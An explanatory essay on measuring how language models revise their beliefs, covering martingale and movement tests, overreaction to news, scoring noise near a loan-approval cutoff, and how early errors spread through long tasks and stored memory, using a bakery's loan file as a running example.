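A lender has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but it can check much sooner whether the evidence justifies changes in its model's estimates. In one version of the bakery's file, the model's estimated chance of repayment rose from 80% to 88% to 95% although nobody had added a document. One such file proves little, because a second reading of old accounts can reveal something the first missed. But if a model weighs evidence properly, the changes in its estimates over hundreds of files should have certain statistical properties. Two tests check for these properties, and neither requires knowing which borrowers repaid.

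### The martingale test

A rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If a loan officer puts the bakery's chance of repayment at 80% but expects to put it at 90% tomorrow, she already has grounds for 90% and should say so today. This rule is the martingale property:

E[bₜ₊₁ | bₜ] = bₜ

Here bₜ is today's probability and bₜ₊₁ is the probability after the next review. The left side is the average of bₜ₊₁ over everything the reasoner might learn in between. The rule allows large changes as long as they balance out. If 84% of the loans that the officer rates at 80% later rise to 95%, her rating for the other 16% has to fall almost to zero.

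He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test by fitting a straight line through many changes of belief:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

Δb is the change in belief, b_prior is the belief before the change, and ε is whatever the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. It should be zero, because the prior belief should not predict how the belief will change. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further towards the view already held, whatever the evidence. A negative slope means that strong beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, which happens when a model gives too much weight to new information and too little to its earlier belief.

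Suppose the lender's model reviews 100 loans that it rated at 80% and 100 that it rated at 30%. If the average rating rises by 3 points in the first group and falls by 2 in the second, the slope is 5 points over a gap of 50, or 0.10. But if every loan's rating rises by 5 points, the slope is zero even though the change was predictable. A lender that uses the test should also check that the average change is close to zero.

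### The movement test

A person who keeps changing their mind should be learning something along the way. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, gave this idea a precise form for yes-or-no questions. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when the person is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For a rational reasoner, the two must match on average:

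expected sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

A forecast that goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 changes by 0.2 four times, so its movement is 4 × 0.2², or 0.16. Its uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the movement did not reduce it overall.

The equality follows from the martingale property. For a single step, a little algebra shows that movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals:

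(2pₜ − 1) × (pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The reasoner already knows pₜ, and the expected value of pₜ − pₜ₊₁ is zero, so the product is zero on average as well.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a bet that both will come up heads. The chance of winning starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, and the movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75.

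The bakery's path from 80% to 88% to 95% has the opposite fault from the zigzag. The model becomes much more certain (its uncertainty falls by 0.113) with very little movement (0.011). Sound learning can produce such a path on one file, and Augenblick and Rabin show that no single path of small changes can prove a reasoner irrational. Proving that a reasoner moves too much is nearly as hard. A rational reasoner who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, but it would take 68 changes of 20 percentage points to exceed that threshold. The lender therefore has to pool many files, and Augenblick and Rabin advise against the simplest version of their test unless the total movement in the data is at least 3.

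The movement test misses unjustified changes that start from pₜ = 0.5, because the first bracket is then zero. For example, a model that raised every 50% estimate to 75% would pass. Checking the average change would catch this error, which is a reason to run both tests.

Human forecasters also revise their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed running probabilities that over 3,000 people gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify.

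### Growing more certain by reasoning alone

He and colleagues applied the martingale test to six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered questions from forecasting sites, assessed contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a conference should accept it. They reasoned step by step, and after each step GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability. Each model was tested separately with no special instructions, with a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief.

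With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for contested opinions. The prompt to be self-critical made little difference to the overall average, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no special instructions. Oddly, the three negative slopes all came from the paper acceptance task with the prompt to argue for the existing belief.

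A slope of 0.037 compounds because it applies to every step. Suppose that beliefs above 50% tend to rise and beliefs below it tend to fall, so that 50% is the neutral point. Each step then multiplies a belief's distance from 50% by 1.037. After 20 steps, that distance has grown by a factor of 1.037²⁰, or about 2.07, and a belief of 60% has become 71%. At the rate for contested opinions, the distance doubles in seven steps, and a belief of 60% would pass 100% at the 17th step. Since that is impossible, the true slope must shrink as beliefs become extreme, so the doubling in 20 steps shows only the scale of the effect and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

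He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but its effect varied by subject. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question from opposite sides, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. In debates about contested opinions, the slope averaged about 0.072, down from 0.103 with step-by-step reasoning. Entrenchment was worse with debate only on paper acceptance, where all 18 slopes were positive and averaged about 0.14.

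He and colleagues also compared the slopes with accuracy, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, the fitted line gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. A model with average entrenchment therefore did about as well as one that always answered 50%.

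### How much the Martingale Score proves

A predictable change in belief shows that either the earlier or the later belief is flawed, but not which one. If a model's first estimate is too close to 50%, say 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, then further reasoning that takes it to 80% produces a positive slope and a better forecast. He and colleagues found a small overall tendency for reasoning to move beliefs closer to the truth, so some of the measured entrenchment may be useful in this way. The link between entrenchment and worse Brier scores suggests that much of it isn't, but that link is a correlation between set-ups, and a model that forecasts poorly may be both inaccurate and entrenched without the entrenchment causing the inaccuracy. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link to Brier scores for paper acceptance.

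A larger problem is that GPT-4o was told to give its own probability as an independent observer after reading each step. The numbers therefore measure how convincing the reasoning looked to a reader, which isn't necessarily what the reasoning model would have said. He et al. defend this choice because users also see only the text. They report correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78 between GPT-4o and three other model judges, and of 0.88 and 0.72 with two people who each rated about 20 problems. But if a one-sided argument gradually persuades every reader, the readers will all agree and the slope will still be positive. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so later steps could have influenced the numbers it gave to earlier ones.

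*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a judge. When there are only a few possible answers, researchers can use the model's output probabilities to calculate the exact probability it gives each answer, then check whether those probabilities behave like a martingale as the model adds to its own text. A lender that runs an open model could do the same with "approve" and "decline".

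Random errors in the measured beliefs also distort the slope, but in the other direction. If a judge scores the first belief too high, the next score will probably be lower, and the belief will appear to have fallen. Suppose that true beliefs have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.20 and that each measurement adds an independent error of 0.05. A perfectly rational model would then show a slope of −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. Since this bias is negative, random error could have hidden some entrenchment in the results of He and colleagues but couldn't have created it. Random error also inflates the result of the movement test, because each new measurement adds about 0.005 of movement even if the model has learned nothing.

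More specific evidence of growing confidence is mixed. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) looked for a "confidence ratchet", in which a model's confidence falls at a mistaken step and then recovers as the model continues reasoning. It measured how much confidence was regained at the next step after each of 117 drops in four open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. A ratchet should make recovery stronger after errors than after drops in correct reasoning, but recovery after errors was 7 percentage points weaker, with a 95% interval from 26 points weaker to 12 points stronger. This rules out a strong ratchet in these models, though not a mild one.

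The models that He and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. That is encouraging because most leading models now have similar training, but He and colleagues say they didn't study this kind of reasoning systematically.

### When new data arrives

The entrenchment results come from models that received no new information after they began reasoning. Akke, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) ran both tests on models that received new data at every step, and found the opposite. In their paper, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose which chemistry and biology experiments to run next. After each batch of choices, the software looked up the real results and added them to the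 prompt before the model chose again. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the first model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination.

The researchers corrected both tests for random errors in these estimates, which would make even a perfectly rational model appear to overreact. After the correction, movement still exceeded the fall in uncertainty and the slope was still negative, at every step. The same was true when the prompt replaced the chemical names with unlabelled options. Beliefs moved most after the first batch of results, when the models apparently discarded most of their earlier beliefs. Akke and colleagues also derived beliefs from the experiments that the models chose. These agreed fairly well with the beliefs in the written reasoning (a correlation of 0.76), so the overreaction wasn't just emphatic wording.

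The two studies suggest that a model tends to become more certain when it rereads its own reasoning and to overreact to new information. They used different models and subjects, so this explanation still needs to be tested on one set of models. It does fit both errors in the bakery's reviews, where confidence rose although the file had not changed, and a late payment of 900 euros turned an approval into a refusal.

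Models may update their beliefs less accurately as an interaction gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' belief updates in games with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs matched the ideal reasoner's much better than their stated beliefs did, but both moved further from the ideal as the interaction went on.

### News and forecasts

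Researchers can test how a model updates on news by comparing its change in forecast with that of a crowd. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, collected 1,613 pairs, each made up of a forecasting question and a news item from a time when forecasters on the website Metaculus were discussing that question. They tested three small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the ordinary models they were built on. Each model gave a probability before and after reading the news item.

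The paper's main conclusion is that the models changed their probabilities too little. But when the prompt contained all the news since the question opened, rather than only the latest item, the two larger reasoning models did worse and often reported a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed. In a version of the task where the models answered only "up", "down" or "still", the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" on 221 cases with an unchanged forecast when given one news item, and on 278 when given all the news. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models treat old and new items as equally important, whereas people discount what they already knew.

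The evidence that the models under-respond is weaker than it looks. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of less than about 10 percentage points, while the crowd's forecast could move by one. The test of direction also counted the smallest shift in the crowd's forecast as a change, so a model that sensibly kept its answer when the crowd moved by one point got no credit.

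A model can become overconfident when new articles repeat old news. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that a forecaster who treats each observation as independent will count the same evidence several times. Suppose a report doubles the odds of an outcome. Reading it once justifies moving from 50% to 67%. If three newspapers print the same report and the model treats each as separate evidence, it reaches 89%. The bakery's file has this problem too, because four notes with the words "comfortable cash flow" all come from Monday's reading of one set of accounts.

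Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how far forecasts move for no good reason. They had two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, search an archive of 17.4 million news articles and forecast 500 events, of which 15% happened. Although each forecast was the median of five attempts, when Qwen ran twice on identical questions with different random seeds, its forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% of them switched sides of 50%.

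Qwen's average forecast was 20% when the search found no usable articles and 46% when it found three to five. Questions that attract more coverage may differ from the rest, so Lu and Zhang also added five balanced articles to each question. This raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The effect is smaller than the raw comparison suggests, but the model still treated the amount of coverage as evidence.

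Reading news articles made Qwen's forecasts worse, raising its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. A forecaster who answered 15% every time would have scored 0.127. Qwen's score with articles improved to 0.222 when it made a separate forecast from each article and the software took the median. It improved to 0.184 when the prompt stressed how often such events usually happen and the software kept fewer, more relevant articles. Lu and Zhang also showed that a few fabricated articles could shift forecasts substantially, whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

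Stronger models seem to use news better. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions with and without up to ten news snippets. With the news, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%, while GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall in any of the six subjects, and its Brier score improved in five. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the results are a reason not to assume that every model has the weaknesses of a small one. In one of the failures, a model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 would close above 6,050 on a given day, then changed its answer after reading headlines about record highs.

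Repeated updating can also improve forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two forecasting agents as they searched for information. One, DeepForecaster-PPO, improved its Brier score from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded beliefs on 229 questions, with little change over the final quarter of the search. The other improved on two of three question sets. Both agents became more confident on all three sets, so rising confidence was not a reliable sign of improving forecasts.

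### Caution relative to markets

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a large study, found that models were cautious, whereas the other studies found that they overreacted. It introduced Prophet Arena, a continuing test in which models forecast events on the betting exchange Kalshi, all using the same news and market prices. Over 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, GPT-5 and the market had nearly equal Brier scores (0.184 and 0.187). In a subset of 100 events, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that did happen. Llama 4 Scout rarely went close to 100% even when the market was nearly certain, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market.

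This comparison exaggerates the caution somewhat. Among outcomes that happened, the better-informed forecaster will tend to have given the higher probability, so a model that merely has less information than the market will look overcautious. The models also fell behind the market in the last hours before an event ended, but they depended on a search agent for news, while traders could follow a match live. Yang, Mahns and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours for this reason. Cautious forecasts can also be unstable, since a model can stay around 60% and still change its forecast erratically from one review to the next.

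A finding about people may explain part of the remaining contradiction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A typical headline is weak evidence, while the score five minutes before the end of a match is very strong evidence. Akke and colleagues cite a card experiment in which language models also overreacted to weak signals. If lending models behave the same way, they will overreact to the café's late payment and underreact to the landlord's notice to leave.

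### Noise near a cutoff

Even a model with no tendency to entrench or overreact can reverse a sound decision if its scores are noisy. Suppose the lender also has the model score each application from 0 to 1 and approves those with at least 0.60. One applicant's true score, meaning the average if the model scored the unchanged file thousands of times, is 0.63. Each score varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05. This is realistic, since Lu and Zhang measured an average difference of 6 points between identical runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.053 per run if the errors follow a bell curve.

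The cutoff is 0.03 below the true score, or 0.6 standard deviations. With this error distribution, a single review has a 27% chance of scoring below the cutoff and reversing the approval. If the lender runs five independent reviews, the chance that all of them uphold the approval is 0.73⁵, or about 20%, so the chance that at least one reverses it is about 80%.

How much harm this does depends on how the software handles a reversal. If only the latest review counts, the applicant has a 27% chance of being refused, however many reviews came before. If the first refusal closes the file, the chance is 80%, and every extra review raises it. The second rule is less prudent than it may look, because each review gives an applicant near the cutoff another chance to be refused.

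Reversals are much rarer far from the cutoff. An applicant with a true score of 0.75 is three standard deviations above it, and five reviews produce a reversal less than 1% of the time. A lender that finds frequent reversals should therefore first check whether they cluster near the cutoff, as they would if noise caused them, or also affect clear cases.

### Averaging, smoothing and margins

The simplest remedy is to average several scores before comparing them with the cutoff. Averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation by √n, so five scores reduce it from 0.05 to 0.022. The average then falls below 0.60 only about 9% of the time.

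This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the scores share half of their random variation (a correlation of 0.5), perhaps because the model reads the notes from its previous review, the average of five still falls below the cutoff 22% of the time, hardly better than a single score. Averaging, like voting, also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Smoothing is a running version of the average that needs only one new score per review:

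sₜ = λ × xₜ + (1 − λ) × sₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the new score, sₜ is the smoothed score and λ is the weight of the new score. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the smoothed score settles at about 0.017 after many reviews, and the smoothed score falls below the cutoff about 4% of the time. On a new file, however, the smoothed score starts at Monday's single score, which still has a weight of 41% after four more reviews, so smoothing would mostly preserve Monday's result in a decision due by Friday.

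It also reacts late to real changes. If the applicant's true score drops from 0.63 to 0.55, the smoothed score falls on average to 0.614, 0.601 and 0.591 over the next three reviews, crossing the cutoff only at the third. Averaging over the last five days causes a similar delay. Scoring the applicant five times on the same day avoids the delay but takes five times as much computation.

A lender can also require a margin for reversal. It still approves new applications at 0.60 but withdraws an approval only if a later score falls below, say, 0.55. The table shows how often each rule would reverse an existing approval, assuming all the scores were produced after any change in the applicant's situation.

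| Rule for reversing an approval | True score still 0.63 | True score now 0.57 | True score now 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score below 0.60 | 27% | 73% | 98% |
| Average of five scores below 0.60 | 9% | 91% | almost 100% |
| One score below 0.55 | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| Average of five scores below 0.55 | under 0.1% | 19% | 99% |

At 0.63 the approval should stand, and in the other two columns the lender should withdraw it. Averaging improves all three columns. The margin prevents more mistaken reversals but also keeps approvals that have become wrong, and combining it with averaging misses four out of five moderate declines. The margin also lets someone who applied last week keep a loan that a new applicant with the same score of 0.58 would be refused. A margin is therefore easiest to defend where a mistaken reversal is much more harmful than a late one, such as when the bakery has already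 ordered its oven.

The software can avoid much of the delay by treating a new score of the same file differently from a score based on new facts. While the file stays the same, a change in the score is probably noise or drift, so the software should apply both the average and the margin. When a document arrives that the lender's rules list as important, such as the landlord's notice, the software can discard the old scores, score the updated file five times and compare the average with 0.60. People should write that list in advance, because a model that overreacts to weak evidence would also be poor at deciding which evidence justifies discarding the old scores.

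## How an early error spreads through later steps

Averaging several scores can't help when they all start from the same wrong figure. The bakery's 14,000 euros of free cash, for example, wrongly includes the one-off insurance payment. That figure goes into the ratio, the reasons and the notes for Tuesday, so the result can be wrong even if every later step is done correctly. Errors in the context can also make a model more likely to make new ones, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

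### The compounding formula

The simplest account treats a long task as a chain of t steps. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, the probability of success is pᵗ. Solving for the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
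|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A model that reads figures with 99% accuracy would misread at least one figure in 26% of loan files with 30 figures each. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would let it read about ten times as many figures with the same chance of making no errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can hide large gains on long ones.

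The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. These assumptions don't hold in general. For example, errors may cluster in difficult files. If a model makes no errors in half of the files and gets 98% of steps right in the other half, its average accuracy is 99%, but 57% of 100-step files contain no error, compared with the formula's 37%. If a model fixes half of its errors before the next step, a step accuracy of 99% becomes an effective 99.5%, which moves the 50% point from 69 steps to 138. In both cases the formula is too pessimistic. It is too optimistic if accuracy falls as the task goes on, as Sinha and colleagues found.

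### Errors in the history lead to new errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told all of them to answer without reasoning first.

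All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy at the start was well above that. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up values or only added them, so most of the difficulty came from keeping a total while doing both.

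The decline could be due to the longer context, the model's own earlier mistakes, or both. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and controlled what share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as right if it added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 because of the length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. This further drop is due to self-conditioning, in which a model is more likely to make mistakes when the text it reads contains its own earlier errors. Self-conditioning differs from anchoring on an earlier score because it increases the number of new mistakes, whatever the earlier score was.

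The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as more errors were planted in it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to write the most likely continuation of its context, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

The thinking versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before each answer, did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Asking Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, so written reasoning alone probably does not explain the difference.

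This is strong evidence, but only for a narrow task. For realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read existing descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, because an agent's repeated useless searches may have other causes. A thinking model also gives a lender only limited protection, because it may make fewer new mistakes after reading a wrong figure but can still use that figure.

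### How many steps models can complete

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not process more than six. Long reasoning can lead a model away from a right answer, as the work on answer drift showed, but models needed it for this task.

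Newer tests use different tasks, so they can't update these figures directly. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length code. This took 196 sequential tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of those were development runs that the researchers stopped. The success rate was therefore between 20% and 62%, which corresponds to a step accuracy of 99.2% to 99.8% under the formula.

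Frontier models of 2026 also do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models that write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (the latter run in the coding tool Claude Code) scored about a fifth as well at 13 steps as on short sequences. Astra's score fell considerably less when it was run in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. Scenes with more steps may also be harder in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from accumulated errors.

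### Why checking and trimming are only partial fixes

Sinha and colleagues tried to limit the spread of errors by having models check their total before every new step. The prompt told the model to re-validate its last answer and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. Gemma 3 improved in the early turns, but the checks used so much text that it ran out of context sooner and then failed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, because they overthought the task and often failed at the check itself, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes. Re-adding 50 numbers is itself a 50-step task, so the check can go wrong in the same way as the original addition.

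Trimming the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when the software kept only the most recent turns, and shorter histories helped more. But a running total is unusually well suited to trimming, since the latest total contains everything the next step needs. In a loan decision, by contrast, the latest note doesn't contain the accounts. Even in the running-total task, trimming can only prevent new errors, not correct a total that is already wrong.

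Removing the wrong text can also do damage. In the MD5 experiment, success collapsed when the software deleted the model's own reasoning between calls. Moving the same words into the model's visible replies did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 of the 196 steps. *LEAD* (2026) reports that dividing a task into isolated steps improves reliability more than shortening the context does, but that too much isolation prevents the model from recovering from errors. A lender should therefore decide which text each review needs, and test that choice, before deleting text just because it is old.

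### Which part of the work fails first

A single accuracy score can't show whether a model misread the latest document, forgot an old one, or lost a figure it was carrying forward. Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) scored these three errors separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 20 ledgers of 400 records in each condition. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and recognise whether the record's code had appeared before.

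Of the three abilities, only recognising duplicates got worse as the runs went on. The counter was right at all 8,000 steps, and errors in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. If a run had not yet made a duplicate error, its chance of making one was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% per step afterwards. Repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier caused no more errors late in the ledger than early on. The additional errors came from repeats of much earlier records and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as old. Errors of the second kind rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740.

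Additional text changed which part failed. When the software inserted an irrelevant passage before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, but the passage had no detectable effect on the current record. A list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors to about a quarter of their previous rate in one of the two replications, but the counter again failed in every run. A lender that adds reminders to help its model spot repeated invoices should check that they don't cause errors in the figures the model carries forward.

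Serval then introduced a single error by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. The wrong count persisted in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20. The same repeated reminder also helped when the irrelevant passage was present, with no counter errors in 20 runs. Errors occurred in 15 runs without the reminder and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced it. A single reminder was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one after their first error, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again.

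The experiment used a trivial counter and a small model, and thinking might change the result. The reminder also came from software that knew the true count. But the experiment suggests restating important figures each time in long reviews, so that the model doesn't have to copy them from its own history. An incorrect reminder would presumably spread just as reliably, so those figures need a trustworthy source.

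### A misread figure in the loan file

If the bakery's file keeps only summaries, it has no source for checking the 14,000 euros in Monday's note. Each reviewer recalculates the ratio from that figure and confirms it, so by Friday the file contains four successful checks of the ratio, but nobody has checked the 14,000 euros. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation", in which later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, and the results agree with each other but are all wrong.

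When an agent cites its stored memory, that is little assurance that its answer is correct. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted wrong values in the stored memory of an agent using a Qwen3 model. By the end of the conversation, 80% of those values were still there, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the altered record. Without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases.

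In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested whether such an error can be corrected later. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, but a note wrongly gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model gets $55 instead of $46. A new session receives only a short memory of the first and a message that the pens subtotal is wrong. When the memory kept the purchases, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 found the right total in 99% to 100% of cases. When it kept only the wrong total, neither model ever did, and adding filler to make that memory longer did not help.

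Nobody could recompute a total without the prices, so the models' failure to do so is unsurprising. The answers they gave instead are more worrying. Both models declined to answer when the memory was empty. The table shows what they did when the memory held the old wrong total but not the purchases.

| Model | Gave a wrong total when free to decline | Repeated the old total when the form required a number |
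|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

The newest models were careful only when the form allowed it. Loan software often has a required field for free cash, and these results suggest that the field should also accept "insufficient information".

The error also spread when Kwon repeated the process over eight purchases, with a model keeping a running total and passing a short summary from each step to the next. Planting one wrong subtotal at the start made an average of 7.3 of the eight totals wrong for Llama and 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the planted error, none was wrong. The purchases were synthetic and far simpler than a set of accounts, but the setup closely matches one in which each reviewer summarises a file for the next.

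Repeated summarising can also introduce errors. Suppose Monday's note had read "14,000 euros, possibly including a one-off insurance payment". By Friday, the summary might have lost the word "possibly". In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a Gemma model changed an event's status (planned, uncertain or completed) in 15.8% of cases when it first wrote its memories, and in 78.1% by the fourth round of rewriting. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. The mix of memories also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found a similar shift towards certainty when models repeatedly paraphrased medical text.

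Repeated summarising can also lose rules. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 unusual requirements in a long conversation and had a model summarise it, then summarise the summary after more work. The share of requirements still intact fell from 91% after one round to 46% after three, and the model fell back on common defaults in place of the rest. A lender's instruction to exclude one-off income could be lost this way, and a reviewer without it might accept the 14,000 euros even with the accounts in view.

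### Repairing the file

The first repair is to give every review the source records. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) contrasts memory that keeps raw copies, which let a system recover a lost detail, with repeated summaries, where each loss adds to the last. Copying the source into the summary works only while it fits. In Kwon's eight-purchase chain, summaries were limited to 200 characters, and once the purchases no longer fitted, the models never recovered the right total. The bakery's accounts should therefore stay outside the summary, where the software can load them again.

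An AI system's memory should include a visible warning when records are missing. In Kwon's test, when the memory held only some of the purchases, Claude Opus 4.8 presented their sum as the full total in all 96 cases. After Kwon added a line stating how many of the original items remained, Claude pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only six.

The file should also store facts and conclusions separately. A fact is an entry such as "3,000 euros, received 12 March, bank description: insurance settlement", with a link to the statement. "Comfortable cash flow" is a conclusion, which the software can discard and rebuild. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, all the facts stored as separate entries survived heavy compression of the conversation, while ordinary context lost 60% of them. But separate storage preserves wrong facts equally well, so it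 matters how entries get into the file. Kwon tested mem0, a widely available memory system in which a model extracts the facts. On average, each of its memories contained 38 numbers that had not appeared in the original conversation, some of them invented. Where possible, software should copy figures directly from the bank's data.

Ordinary code should then recompute every derived figure. Kwon describes a check that recalculates the answer from a new summary, compares it with the answer from the full records, and rejects the summary if they differ. The check caught all 456 summaries with missing items, regardless of which model was due to read them. It would still pass the bakery's file if both calculations counted the insurance payment as income, so a person or system has to classify unclear payments first.

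Finding an error doesn't remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an old error that affects what an agent does and an error that the agent writes into a new summary. Suppose Monday's note contains an incorrect figure of 14,000 euros, and Tuesday's reviewer summarizes it as "strong repayment capacity". Deleting Monday's note leaves that phrase in Tuesday's summary.

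In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in the third turn of simulated 15-turn conversations and tracked it to the end. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error soon became rare in ordinary answers but lasted longer in the stored memory and in replies to direct questions. Restoring the memory alone removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, restoring the dialogue alone removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. They tested these repairs on only one small model, but the result supports correcting the memory and the dialogue together.

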